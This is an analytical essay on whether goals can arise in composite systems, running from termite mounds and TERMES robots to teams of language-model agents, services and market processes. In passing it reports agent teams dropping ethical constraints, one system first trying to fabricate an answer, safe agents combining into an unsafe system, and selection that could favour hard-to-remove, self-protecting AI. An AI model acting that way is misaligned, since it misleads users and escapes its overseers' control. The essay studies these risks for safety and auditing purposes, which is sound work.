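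*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency", which depends on what a system does and doesn't require experience. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025) propose measuring cognition by how efficiently a living system searches a space of possible solutions. For a damaged mound, one could compare the number of pellets termites use to close a hole with the number that workers acting at random would need. The termites would surely use fewer, but that alone wouldn't show that the colony has a goal. Water running downhill also reaches the lowest point of a basin far more efficiently than a random search would, and workers might follow a humidity gradient to a hole in much the same way.

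### Workers, colonies and lineages

The result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on how long one waits and what one counts as part of the system. They give the example of a thermostat whose heater has been replaced with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat by itself fails the test. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

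For a termite, the shortest timescale is the life of one worker. Suppose that dropping pellets at the edge of the damp air began to make the nest stuffier. A single pellet has almost no effect on the nest, and the effect comes long after the worker has walked away, so it is hard to see how the worker could detect the change and adjust. It would very probably fail the test for ventilation as a goal, but it might pass for a smaller one. The *Zootermopsis* workers that Howse studied rock their heads to press a particle into place and then check whether it has stuck. If an experimenter arranged for rocking to loosen the particle and holding still to fix it, a worker that learned to hold still would show that its goal was a firmly fixed particle.

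Termites change their nests over the lifetime of a colony. Invernizzi and Ruxton describe how the ant *Temnothorax albipennis* builds a circular wall around its colony, then takes it down and builds another farther out when the colony outgrows it. The royal chamber of *Macrotermes* grows in a similar way. Cosarinsky (2011), in *The Nest Growth of the Neotropical Mound-Building Termite, Cornitermes cumulans*, compared three nests of different sizes in Argentina under the microscope. In the smallest, the underground walls were piles of lens-shaped pellets, with pores making up 10–20% of their volume. The floor of the largest was a dense, cemented mass with about 2% pores. Cosarinsky concluded that the termites take their early walls apart and rearrange the material as the nest grows.

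Such changes suit a growing colony, but they need not mean that the workers have begun to follow different rules. A thermostat turns the heating on more often in winter without altering how it works, and workers guided by the queen's scent can likewise enlarge her chamber without changing how they respond to it. Felling the trees in Ivory Coast changed both the workers' cues and what their building did for the colony, so it doesn't show whether the colony has goals either.

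A proper test would change only the consequences of building. An experimenter might fit a mound with pipes and fans so that each new ridge on the outside made the air in the nest worse, while keeping the surface as warm and damp as before. If the colony stopped building ridges over the next few years, this would be good evidence that it was pursuing better air. Workers live for weeks and their replacements hatch with the same inherited responses, so something other than the individual workers would have to preserve the change in behavior. The mixture of workers of different ages might do this, or the mound itself might, if Turner is right that its structure guides the swarm. The research on repair includes no such experiment, so whether a colony can adapt in this way remains an open question, though it would not need this ability to repair its mound.

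Over thousands of generations, the answer is probably yes. If ridges began to suffocate colonies, and some colonies already inherited a tendency to build fewer of them, those colonies would leave more descendants and the inherited responses would change. A termite lineage together with natural selection therefore adapts its policy to the consequences, as a thermostat together with its designers does. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

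Even so, ventilation would be a goal of the lineage only as a means to reproduction. If better air no longer helped colonies to reproduce, selection would stop favouring it, just as the mouse stops adjusting to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese.

Some will take this as a reason to reject the definition, since a lineage has no expectations and nothing in it chooses anything. Kenton and colleagues sometimes define an agent as a system that is aware of the changed consequences, but their procedure detects only that the policy responds to them. A system can therefore pass the test without representing a goal. A lineage of termites can adapt when the consequences of building change, although no part of it encodes a well-ventilated nest. Representing a goal is also not enough to pass. A thermostat encodes its goal in a dial but fails the test because it cannot adapt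 when the heater becomes a cooler.

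## Where can the goal sit in an artificial system made of many parts?

Biologists have to infer from a termite colony's behaviour whether it has goals. With an artificial system, people can often inspect the program for a part that encodes a goal. This is harder when the system has many parts, because the goal may be in one of them, in all of them or in something they share. The system may behave in much the same way in each case.

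### Robots that build like termites

*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes TERMES, a team of small robots that build with foam bricks and climb over the structure as it grows. As in a termite colony, no individual is in charge, and each robot senses only the bricks and robots near it. The robots coordinate by stigmergy, since each brick one robot places changes where the next can place its own. According to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, a robot can break down without affecting the others.

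Unlike termites, though, the robots build from a plan. A user specifies where the bricks should go, and before building starts, a compiler program turns this into a structpath, a map of the structure seen from above. The map gives the target number of bricks for each square and uses arrows to show which way robots may travel between squares. Every robot gets the same map. Petersen (2014), in *Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots*, calls the user's specification a "blueprint" and explains that the map changes with every structure while the robots' rules stay the same.

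The robots can climb or descend only one brick at a time, and they can't force a brick into a gap between two others. The compiler therefore looks for a set of arrows that contains no loops and lets robots reach every square in steps of at most one brick. If no such set exists, it rejects the structure. For example, it would reject a row with heights of 1, 3 and 1, because no robot could climb the middle stack.

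A robot carrying a brick follows the arrows and may build on a square only if three conditions hold:

1. The stack there is below its target height.
2. Every neighbouring stack with an arrow leading in is either higher than this one or already finished.
3. Every neighbouring stack with an arrow leading out is level with this one, unless the final step between them will be too high to climb.

If all three hold, the robot moves on one square and puts its brick on the square it has just left.

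Suppose a row of three squares has target heights of 1, 2 and 1. The first brick is already in place, so the heights start at 1, 0, 0. A robot carrying a brick climbs onto square 1 and steps down to square 2. The stack there is below its target, the one behind is higher and the one ahead is the same height. The robot moves on to square 3 and puts its brick on square 2, which makes the heights 1, 1, 0.

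When the next loaded robot reaches square 2, the stack still needs a brick, but square 3 is now lower. A brick here would create a drop of two bricks, which no robot could descend, so the third condition is not met. The robot goes on to square 3, where all the conditions hold, and leaves its brick there as it steps off the end. The heights are now 1, 1, 1. The third robot finds square 3 level with square 2 and adds the last brick to square 2, which gives 1, 2, 1.

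Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following these rules will always finish the structure. A square that needs a brick can be off limits only because a neighbour needs one too, and two neighbours can never block each other. Since the arrows form no loops, any chain of blocked squares must end at one where a robot can build. Real robots are less reliable. One built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours, but people corrected small errors by hand and had to reset it six times.

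### A target in every robot

TERMES is decentralised, yet its target is a represented goal. Each robot carries a map of the target heights and compares it with the bricks around it. If someone changes only the maps, from 1, 2, 1 to 1, 1, 1, the robots will build a flat row and stop, just as a room settles at a new temperature when someone turns the thermostat's dial. If someone removes the top brick from a finished 1, 2, 1 structure, the next robot carrying a brick will replace it, because the middle square is below its target again.

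So a system can build much as termites do and still represent what it is building. The humidity-guided robot had no such representation, but an observer watching both machines build could not tell which one had a map. The lack of a foreman and the use of local cues are therefore not enough to show that termites have no plan. The case against a plan rests on the experiments and models described earlier.

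Centrally controlled builders can hold less of the goal than TERMES robots do. In *Reaching New Heights in Multi-Agent Collective Construction*, Rameš and Surynek (2024) give the same kind of building problem to a central planner, which works out in advance when each robot should enter, move, pick up or deliver a block, and leave. The planner can produce such a schedule for a single-storey house. Each robot needs only its own list of moves, so the planner could represent the house while none of the builders did. Each TERMES robot, by contrast, has the complete target, but there is no schedule anywhere in the system, and the same final structure can go up in many different orders.

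When every part has its own copy of a goal, the copies can differ. Suppose one robot's map gives the middle square a height of 2 and all the others give it a height of 1. Once the row reaches 1, 1, 1, the other robots will find nowhere to build, but that robot will add a brick on its next trip. No robot ever removes bricks, so the finished structure will match only that one robot's map.

Some TERMES programs store no design for the finished structure. In one, robots extend straight paths of bricks and sometimes turn left or right at the end of a path to start a branch. The user sets the probability of a turn, and each run produces a different network. Another program lets robots choose among a small fort, a small tower and a pair of staircases. They mark the choice with one, two or three raised bricks on the path leading to the structure, and later robots count these bricks to find out what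 to build. Every robot carries all three designs, but the choice among them is recorded in the structure itself.

### Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts repeatedly, for instance by running commands or editing files, and receives the results. A team of these agents is a composite AI system, one whose results come from the combined activity of several models, agents or programs. People usually state an agent's aim in plain language in its instructions, or prompt, so the aim is often easy to find. Which agents can read the overall aim depends on how people organise the team.

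A lead agent, or orchestrator, often splits up the task and gives each of the other agents a piece. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes teams like this in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, where the lead's teammates research, debug and build in parallel. The overall goal is in the lead's prompt, and its teammates can read only what the lead passes on, unless someone also gives them the whole task. An agent told to fix one function may have no information about the product that function belongs to. This can work well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a result, but do worse as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

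Agents can also work through shared files or a database, where each reads what the others have done and adds to it. This is the arrangement most like stigmergy. But unlike a heap of soil, a shared file can contain a statement of the aim as well as the unfinished work. Every agent with access can then read the aim, and editing one file may redirect the whole team.

Other agents only react to one another's output. One might summarise each complaint a company receives, the next sort the summaries, and the last draft replies. The person who connected the agents had in mind the company's aim of keeping its customers, but that aim may not be in any prompt the agents can read.

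Part of the goal can stay with the user in any of these arrangements. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes people setting the strategy while its model Claude carries out the work. But people don't always write down their whole strategy. A shop owner who wants more sales might ask only for a faster website, and a team of agents could build one without any of them having sales as a goal.

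Large teams often combine these arrangements. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents at Anthropic, one lead and 999 helpers, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Their instructions listed 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), and they also received 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. The lead had to divide up the work, and the helpers had to check with it if a task was unclear. All the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, and they submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a grader checked them.

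The overall aim was therefore in several places. The agents had the list of statements, the database held the tasks that served the aim, and the grader could test whether a proof met it. Some of the encouragement to keep going came from the program that ran the agents, which sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining. The researchers left the agents to work out how to prove the theorem and how to organise themselves within this simple hierarchy.

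Giving agents an aim does not ensure that they can coordinate. The earlier proof took a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days, and the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The researchers solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. The agents had a clear aim from the start, but until then they lacked the up-to-date record of the work that termites get from the mound.

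### Coordination that no single agent accounts for

A team may seem to have a goal of its own if its coordination can't be traced to any one agent. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for such coordination with a guessing game. Each agent in a group names a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Agents can't see one another's guesses and aren't told the group's size. After each round, they are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

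Ten agents that all reason alike will do badly at this game. If they always make the same guess, their total is always a multiple of ten, so with a target of 347 they may alternate between 340 and 350 forever. To win, they have to behave differently from one another. For example, some could change their guesses while others keep theirs.

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. Agents in the control groups received only the rules. Agents in the persona groups also received an invented identity, including an occupation and a personality. Agents in the remaining groups received the rules, a persona, and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

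Riedl measured coordination using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One test calculates

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next)

where V is the group's error, X is one agent's guess (measured from an equal share of the target), and the sum runs over all the agents. S is positive when the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even after adding up what each guess contributes. Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and the group's next result depends only on whether the coins match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the result, but whether they match gives one bit, so S is 1. If ten agents all do the same thing, the formula counts the same information ten times, so S can be negative in a well-aligned group.

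Riedl compared the scores with those from data shuffled to break the links between agents. Only about 3.5% of groups passed this test individually, no more than chance would produce. But the combined result across groups was far too strong to explain by chance in any of the three conditions. This suggests a slight tendency toward coordination in many groups rather than strong coordination in a few.

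The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. The guesses of three agents together reliably carried information about the group's next error only in groups given this instruction. However, three agents gave no more information than the most informative two, so this was mainly alignment between pairs. The agents also took on more distinct roles. For example, one cited its experience of corralling cattle as a reason to start near the middle.

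It is less clear that any of this helped the groups win, because success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Groups did better when their agents' behaviour was both aligned and complementary, but neither quality alone predicted success. Riedl found similar coordination with three other capable models, while groups running the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting in both directions. All these results come from one game, and Riedl did not try to show that a group plays it better than a single agent.

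The division of labour emerged from the agents' interaction, since no prompt assigned the roles they took on. The aim came from the prompts, which stated it to every agent, though the target number was in the game's program, where no agent could read it. The experiment therefore shows how agents can coordinate to pursue a goal they already have, not how a group can acquire a goal that its members lack. Riedl also cautions that this kind of coordination occurs in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought.

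In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested whether communication improves agents' results. They gave agents a shared directory but no set roles. They compared each team with the best result from agents working separately, because more agents get more tries even if they never communicate. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team matched the success rate of four times as many separate agents, and its advantage grew with its size. Teams could also reliably solve a task that no single agent could.

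Another task was to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits. Four communicating agents running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a 1,957-byte program that was 99.4% accurate. The best program from four agents working separately was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes.

Agents working separately could do better than agents that communicated when they had little computing power or no clear measure of progress. A clear measure probably lets agents recognise which of each other's discoveries are worth building on. These results are good evidence that a team can do things its members can't do alone, but they don't show that a team had an aim of its own, because the agents in each team were all working on the same task.

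### Training, and results that nobody aimed at

A goal can also shape a system without being in any prompt, file or plan. Training a language model repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it so that its outputs score better on some measure. The training program encodes that measure and uses it to choose the adjustments, so the goal is represented there. The finished model runs without the training program. It may have acquired a representation of the goal, or only habits that scored well during training, and telling these apart requires tests like those proposed for termite colonies.

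Suppose two shops let programs set the price of the same book. One always charges 5% more than its rival's last price, perhaps because its shop has a better reputation. The other always charges 1% less than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 1.05 × 0.99, or 1.0395, so the price doubles in about 18 rounds. Neither program encodes a goal of raising prices, and neither would act to keep them rising. If the first shop changed its 5% to zero, the price would begin to fall by 1% a round. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might combine in this way to produce unwanted large-scale results.

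Suppose instead that one company owned both shops and trained the programs by rewarding them whenever prices rose, and that the programs ended up with the same two rules. They would behave the same way, but the price rises during training would explain why they had those rules, much as past benefits to colonies may explain how termites build. The goal would have been in the training process, even though neither finished program contained it.

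One system can fit several rows of the table below. In the team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, the goal sat with the lead, with the helpers and in the shared workspace.

| Location of the goal | Parts that can read it | Effect of changing it during the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | None, beyond what the user passes on | None until the user gives new instructions | An owner wants more sales but asks only for a faster website |
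| Compiler or orchestrator | The compiler or lead agent; other parts may see only their own tasks | Parts change course only when they receive new maps, schedules or tasks | A central planner represents a house, and each robot has a list of moves |
| Component | Each part that has a copy | Only the parts with changed copies act differently | Every TERMES robot carries the target heights |
| Shared workspace | Every part that has access and can interpret it | All the parts that read it may change course | Raised bricks show TERMES robots which structure to build |
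| Training process | The training program, but not necessarily the finished parts | None until someone retrains the parts | Pricing programs follow rules that earned rewards when prices rose |
| Nowhere | None | There is no goal to change, only the parts' rules | Two pricing programs drive up a price by reacting to each other |

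## Does the termite argument carry over to composite AI systems?

Termites are a counterexample to two inferences people might draw about a composite AI system. Suppose the system starts doing something nobody asked for, such as keeping people online longer. Someone who inspects its parts and finds no such goal might conclude that the whole will not behave as if it had one, while someone who looks only at the result might conclude that the system is trying to keep people online.

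As far as anyone can tell, no termite aims to build a mound, yet a colony that loses its mound builds another of much the same shape. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the mound as its model case of abilities and goals that appear only in a group. Adopting Dennett's intentional stance, the paper suggests that attributing the goal of building a mound may help predict what a colony does, even if it doesn't help predict what a single termite does. So a system can behave as if it has a goal even if none of its parts has one.

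A system can also produce a useful result without having a goal. Air kept circulating in an abandoned mound, where no colony remained to have one. Workers that respond only to disturbed air will close a hole whether or not the colony has the goal of closing it.

Termites support only a weak version of the first point, because it is still unclear whether a colony has goals or merely behaves as if it does. A simple kind of AI system provides a clearer case.

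### A goal that neither part has

An actor-critic system learns by trial and error and has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that neither part maximises the reward itself. The critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's is to get a high prediction, yet the pair behaves like a single agent pursuing the reward.

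Suppose action A earns 3 points and action B earns 5. The critic learns these values, so the actor chooses B. If the rules change and A now earns 8, the critic corrects its predictions for A, and the actor switches to A. If the critic were frozen before the change, the actor would keep choosing B.

Jørgensen and colleagues call a group a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The prediction must also hold when someone interferes with the system. Changing a detail of the system and then summarising the result should give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the summary. They exclude trivial cases, such as an "agent" indifferent to every outcome, because any behaviour would be rational for it and calling it an agent would not help predict what it does.

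The researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, then tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that pollution would stay the same, this reduced the error by 89% when the median vote decided, and by 95% under a system that charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided, it increased the error by 9%.

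The voting system with charges is an easy case because it selects the option with the greatest total benefit to the citizens, and that total can serve as the country's own goal. Still, the simulation shows that a group may be predictable as one agent under one set of rules but not under another, which interviewing the citizens separately would not reveal.

Jørgensen and colleagues also proved that, roughly, if no part ever changes how it chooses in response to changes elsewhere, the whole can be an agent only in the trivial sense. The proof assumes that the summary distinguishes every situation the parts can distinguish. This result is why freezing the critic matters. A language model is harder to freeze in practice, because even if its weights never change, it can still act differently after reading that conditions have changed.

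### Services that need not form one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. He disputed the assumption, common among people who worried about AI, that a system of rational agents must act as one large agent, calling the case for it "extraordinarily weak".

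One of his reasons is that there is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each service is consistent, so no scoring of the plans could match the group's choices. Services can also compete or criticise one another's proposals, and a customer who distrusts one can ask its rival, which is not possible with a single agent.

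This shows that a system of services need not be a single rational agent, but it could still have goals, just as people pursue goals despite having inconsistent preferences. For example, a group of services could steadily pursue profit while cycling among three equally profitable plans.

Drexler concedes much of this. He accepts that connected services might develop unintended "agent-like behaviors", and sees no bright line between agents and other systems. He also describes system-wide tendencies he calls "tropisms", borrowing the word for a plant's growth towards light. For example, people scrap software that keeps breaking, so the software still in use tends to be good at staying in use, although no program is trying to survive. Drexler says that treating such a tendency as a will is like attributing a will to an economy. This may be a useful way to look at the system, but it doesn't accurately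 describe how the system works.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), doubted that services would stay separate. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice. The company may then merge its narrow systems into one with an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Some program would also have to combine the services for each new task. It would need broad knowledge and long-range plans, and it could use the services to pursue any goals of its own. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that a merged system with an unbounded goal would be dangerous.

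These are good reasons not to rely on services remaining bounded. But in both scenarios the goal has an identifiable source, either the company or the program that combines the services, so neither shows a goal arising from parts that lack it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) comes closer, suggesting that agents of limited ability could form "Group Agents", as people form corporations, and do things that none could do alone. Corporations are an imperfect comparison, though, because many employees know their company's goals.

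In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler later judged that his model fit reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from what he expected. One general model can now fill every role in a system, so the system's parts may be much less narrow than the word "service" suggests.

### Processes that outlast their parts

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) introduces processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out the steps, using the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, and it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than one person. Mound building also fits the description, since workers die and others take over. Unlike the friends, the termites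 do not know where they are going, so a process can be robust in this way whether or not its parts share a goal.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch was mainly concerned with economies. In one of his stories, companies that don't adopt software to automate management fall behind those that do. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. In another version, software replaces engineers before managers, with the same ending. Critch attributes this outcome to competitive pressure, which he describes as a control loop that keeps favouring faster production.

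He declines to call the process an agent because he thinks doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth. That seems right. A thermostat has a temperature setting, but competition works without a setting for how much the world should produce, because companies that produce faster take business from the rest.

Fixing or shutting down one company may therefore achieve little, because another can take over its role. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving the individual AI systems. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, adds that in such cases the structure of a market explains more than the choices of particular firms.

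A company that holds back from destroying air or water bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. This weakens the objection that software that truly served shareholders would destroy neither, since shareholders need both. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI assistants, which may each serve their own users competently and still produce a poor result for everyone. The harm could therefore happen without anyone aiming at it, but this doesn't establish how likely it is, and shareholders can also vote for laws that bind every company at once.

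### How AI composites differ from colonies

Termite colonies survive and reproduce as wholes, so natural selection can favour a worker's response because of what the whole mound does. Many composite AI systems consist of parts that different companies trained for different purposes and that someone connected only recently. Such a system has no past successes that could explain its present form, so its overall effects are more likely than a mound's to be side effects. Its parts are also less likely to serve a common end, because they may belong to rival companies, whereas termites in a colony are usually close relatives. The difference from a colony is much smaller when developers train the parts together, as they do with an actor and a critic.

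Language models can represent the overall task and reason about it. An agent told to rewrite one function may work out from the file names what the product is for, so it is much riskier to assume that no part represents the overall goal when the parts are language models than when they are termites. However, a model that could work out the goal may not do so, or may not use it.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The teams achieved business goals better but followed the standards of behaviour set for them less closely. Agents working on a narrow piece of a problem tended to drop ethical constraints that applied to the whole. An agent that understood the whole problem might make a composite more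 dangerous by pursuing its aim more effectively, or less dangerous by noticing that the team was doing harm and objecting.

Composites can also change faster than termites. A termite lineage may need hundreds of generations to change how its workers build, whereas a company can score several versions of a composite and replace the worst within days. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of language-model teams, describes systems that trace failures to their causes and use what they find to improve themselves. A composite may therefore begin as a collection of unrelated parts and soon acquire functions through selection. If the retraining counts as part of the system, the composite may also adapt to changes in the consequences of its actions fast enough for people to notice, as Kenton and colleagues' test for agents requires.

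Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents could form higher-level agents more easily than animals do, because AI agents can more easily share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour. But at the start of 2025, they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The thousand agents at Anthropic that later wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked together, but their aim came from their instructions.

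The last difference concerns survival. A colony that did nothing to maintain itself would leave no descendants. Drexler lists continuous existence and acting on the world as necessary for organisms but optional for AI systems. A translation service, for example, can work well even if its owner switches it off every night. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly contrasts the deep drives of evolved creatures with the narrow targets of programs. So a composite's capability is not enough reason to assume that it will protect itself. This conclusion is weaker if companies keep whichever systems are hardest to remove, because that would favour self-protection without anyone intending it.

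### Three services and one result

Suppose a video company runs three AI services, each trained to improve one number. The content service's number is the share of suggested videos that people watch to the end, the pricing service's is the share of visitors who subscribe, and the advertising service's is the share of adverts that people click. None of the services has a target for how long people spend online or receives data about it.

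The content service learns to suggest short videos, which people are more likely to finish. The pricing service replaces charges for each video with a flat monthly fee. The advertising service moves adverts into the gaps between videos, where they annoy people less and get more clicks. Before these changes, users watched for an average of 60 minutes a day. The new content rules alone would raise this to 66 minutes, the new pricing alone to 62 and the new advertising alone to 64. Together they raise it to 90, because each short video now leads to another at no extra cost and without interruption. The separate effects add up to 12 minutes, so the other 18 come from the combination.

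So far, the extra viewing time is a side effect. Each service has its new rules because they improved the measure it was trained on, and training would have favoured the same rules if viewing time had fallen. But this depends on the exact targets. If the advertising service's target were the total number of clicks, longer visits would give it more chances to get them, so training could favour rules that kept people watching even if nobody at the company measured viewing time.

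Suppose the company tries several combinations of settings every week and keeps the one with the longest viewing time. After a few months, the combination in use has been kept because it kept people online, so keeping them online is its selected function. If viewing time rose by 2% each week, it would grow from 90 minutes to about 150 in half a year. The program that compares the combinations represents this goal, but none of the three services needs to. Whether the system has a represented goal then depends on whether one counts that program as part of it.

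The verdict would be less clear if the company kept the most profitable combination instead. Longer viewing might have caused the profit, or it might only have accompanied whatever did. To tell, one would need to know whether the company would still have chosen that combination if it had earned the same profit without longer viewing.

The company could also add an overseer, a language-model agent that compares the daily viewing figures with a stored target of 90 minutes and adjusts the three services. The stored target would then be a goal represented within the system. Someone could test this by changing only the target to 60 minutes and seeing whether the overseer began to shorten visits. If the overseer merely mentioned viewing time in its reports, that would not count as representing a goal.

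These verdicts lead to different predictions, though the harm to someone who loses half an hour of sleep is the same in every case. Suppose a regulator limits the number of short videos, and viewing falls from 90 minutes to 75. If the extra time was a side effect, nothing in the system works to restore it. If the company goes on selecting for viewing time and gains 2% a week, viewing will pass 90 minutes again in ten weeks. An overseer might respond the next day by lowering the fee or removing adverts.

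Hammond and colleagues similarly describe moderation bots on a social network that gradually shift users' political views, although each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwanted posts. They offer this as a possible case of a group that seems to pursue a goal. But the shift would be a side effect unless it helped explain why the network kept those bots, or some part of the system used the shift to choose what to do.

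### What tests of the parts can miss

Testing the video company's services one at a time would reveal 12 of the 30 extra minutes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a more general result, that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. For example, one program might only send a code number, while another runs a dangerous command only if it receives the right number. Neither runs the command when tested alone, but together they will run it if the numbers match.

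In the paper's mathematical setting, a tester can still determine whether the whole system is safe by running it long enough, but the number of steps the tester may have to check grows exponentially with the number of agents. If one agent requires 1,000 steps, three could require a billion.

Evidence from real language models is suggestive but less clear. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that results swung dramatically when only the order of the agents' turns changed, although every agent had the same ethical instructions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that good behaviour has to be established afresh at each level of organisation. But it acknowledges that none of the studies it cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so better tests of the individual agents might have caught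 some of the problems.

In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, ethical constraints got lost as agents divided up the work, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. A team can fail in these ways without having a goal of its own, so a search for hidden collective goals could miss these failures too.

Combining parts can also make a system safer. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system in which the agents that check work each see different information. When given an impossible writing task, the system first tried to fabricate an answer, but over five rounds it moved towards refusing and proposing alternatives, without being instructed to. This is only one demonstration, but it suggests that an agent that fails a test alone might be acceptable in a system that catches its mistakes.

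Auditors therefore need to test the assembled system, measure effects that are not among anyone's targets, and repeat the tests when the company changes a part. They cannot test everything. Three services with an old and a new version each can form eight combinations, and ten can form 1,024. When different companies own the services, they may have to run the tests jointly. Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial secrecy could prevent this, and suggest that governments could help arrange the tests. Australia's government has since funded Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), whose *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* deals with these systems specifically.

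### Who is responsible for the whole?

Nobody is to blame when termites build a useless turret, but the video company is responsible for keeping people online even though none of its services was meant to do that, just as a builder is responsible for a badly built wall.

How much blame the company deserves depends on what it knew and did. If it could not reasonably have foreseen the jump to 90 minutes, it may have done nothing wrong at first. If it never tested the services together, it may have been careless. Once it has seen the figures and heard from users who are losing sleep, leaving the services unchanged is a decision. If it selects settings by viewing time, it cannot call the result an accident, even if no engineer programmed a service to keep people watching.

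Responsibility is harder to assign when three suppliers own the services. Hammond and colleagues identify two legal difficulties. First, it may be unclear who, if anyone, is liable for a single agent's actions, because liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and courts have decided few cases about AI agents. Second, it may be unclear how to divide responsibility among several agents. Joint and several liability, which lets an injured person claim the full amount from any responsible party, could help with the second difficulty, but only after a court has decided who the responsible parties are.

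*Institutional AI* (2026) argues for a shift from the safety of individual models to the safety of whole systems. For the video site, responsibility for the whole system could naturally fall to the company that runs the site and connects the services. While each supplier can see only its own number, that company can measure total viewing time and disconnect a service that pushes it too high.
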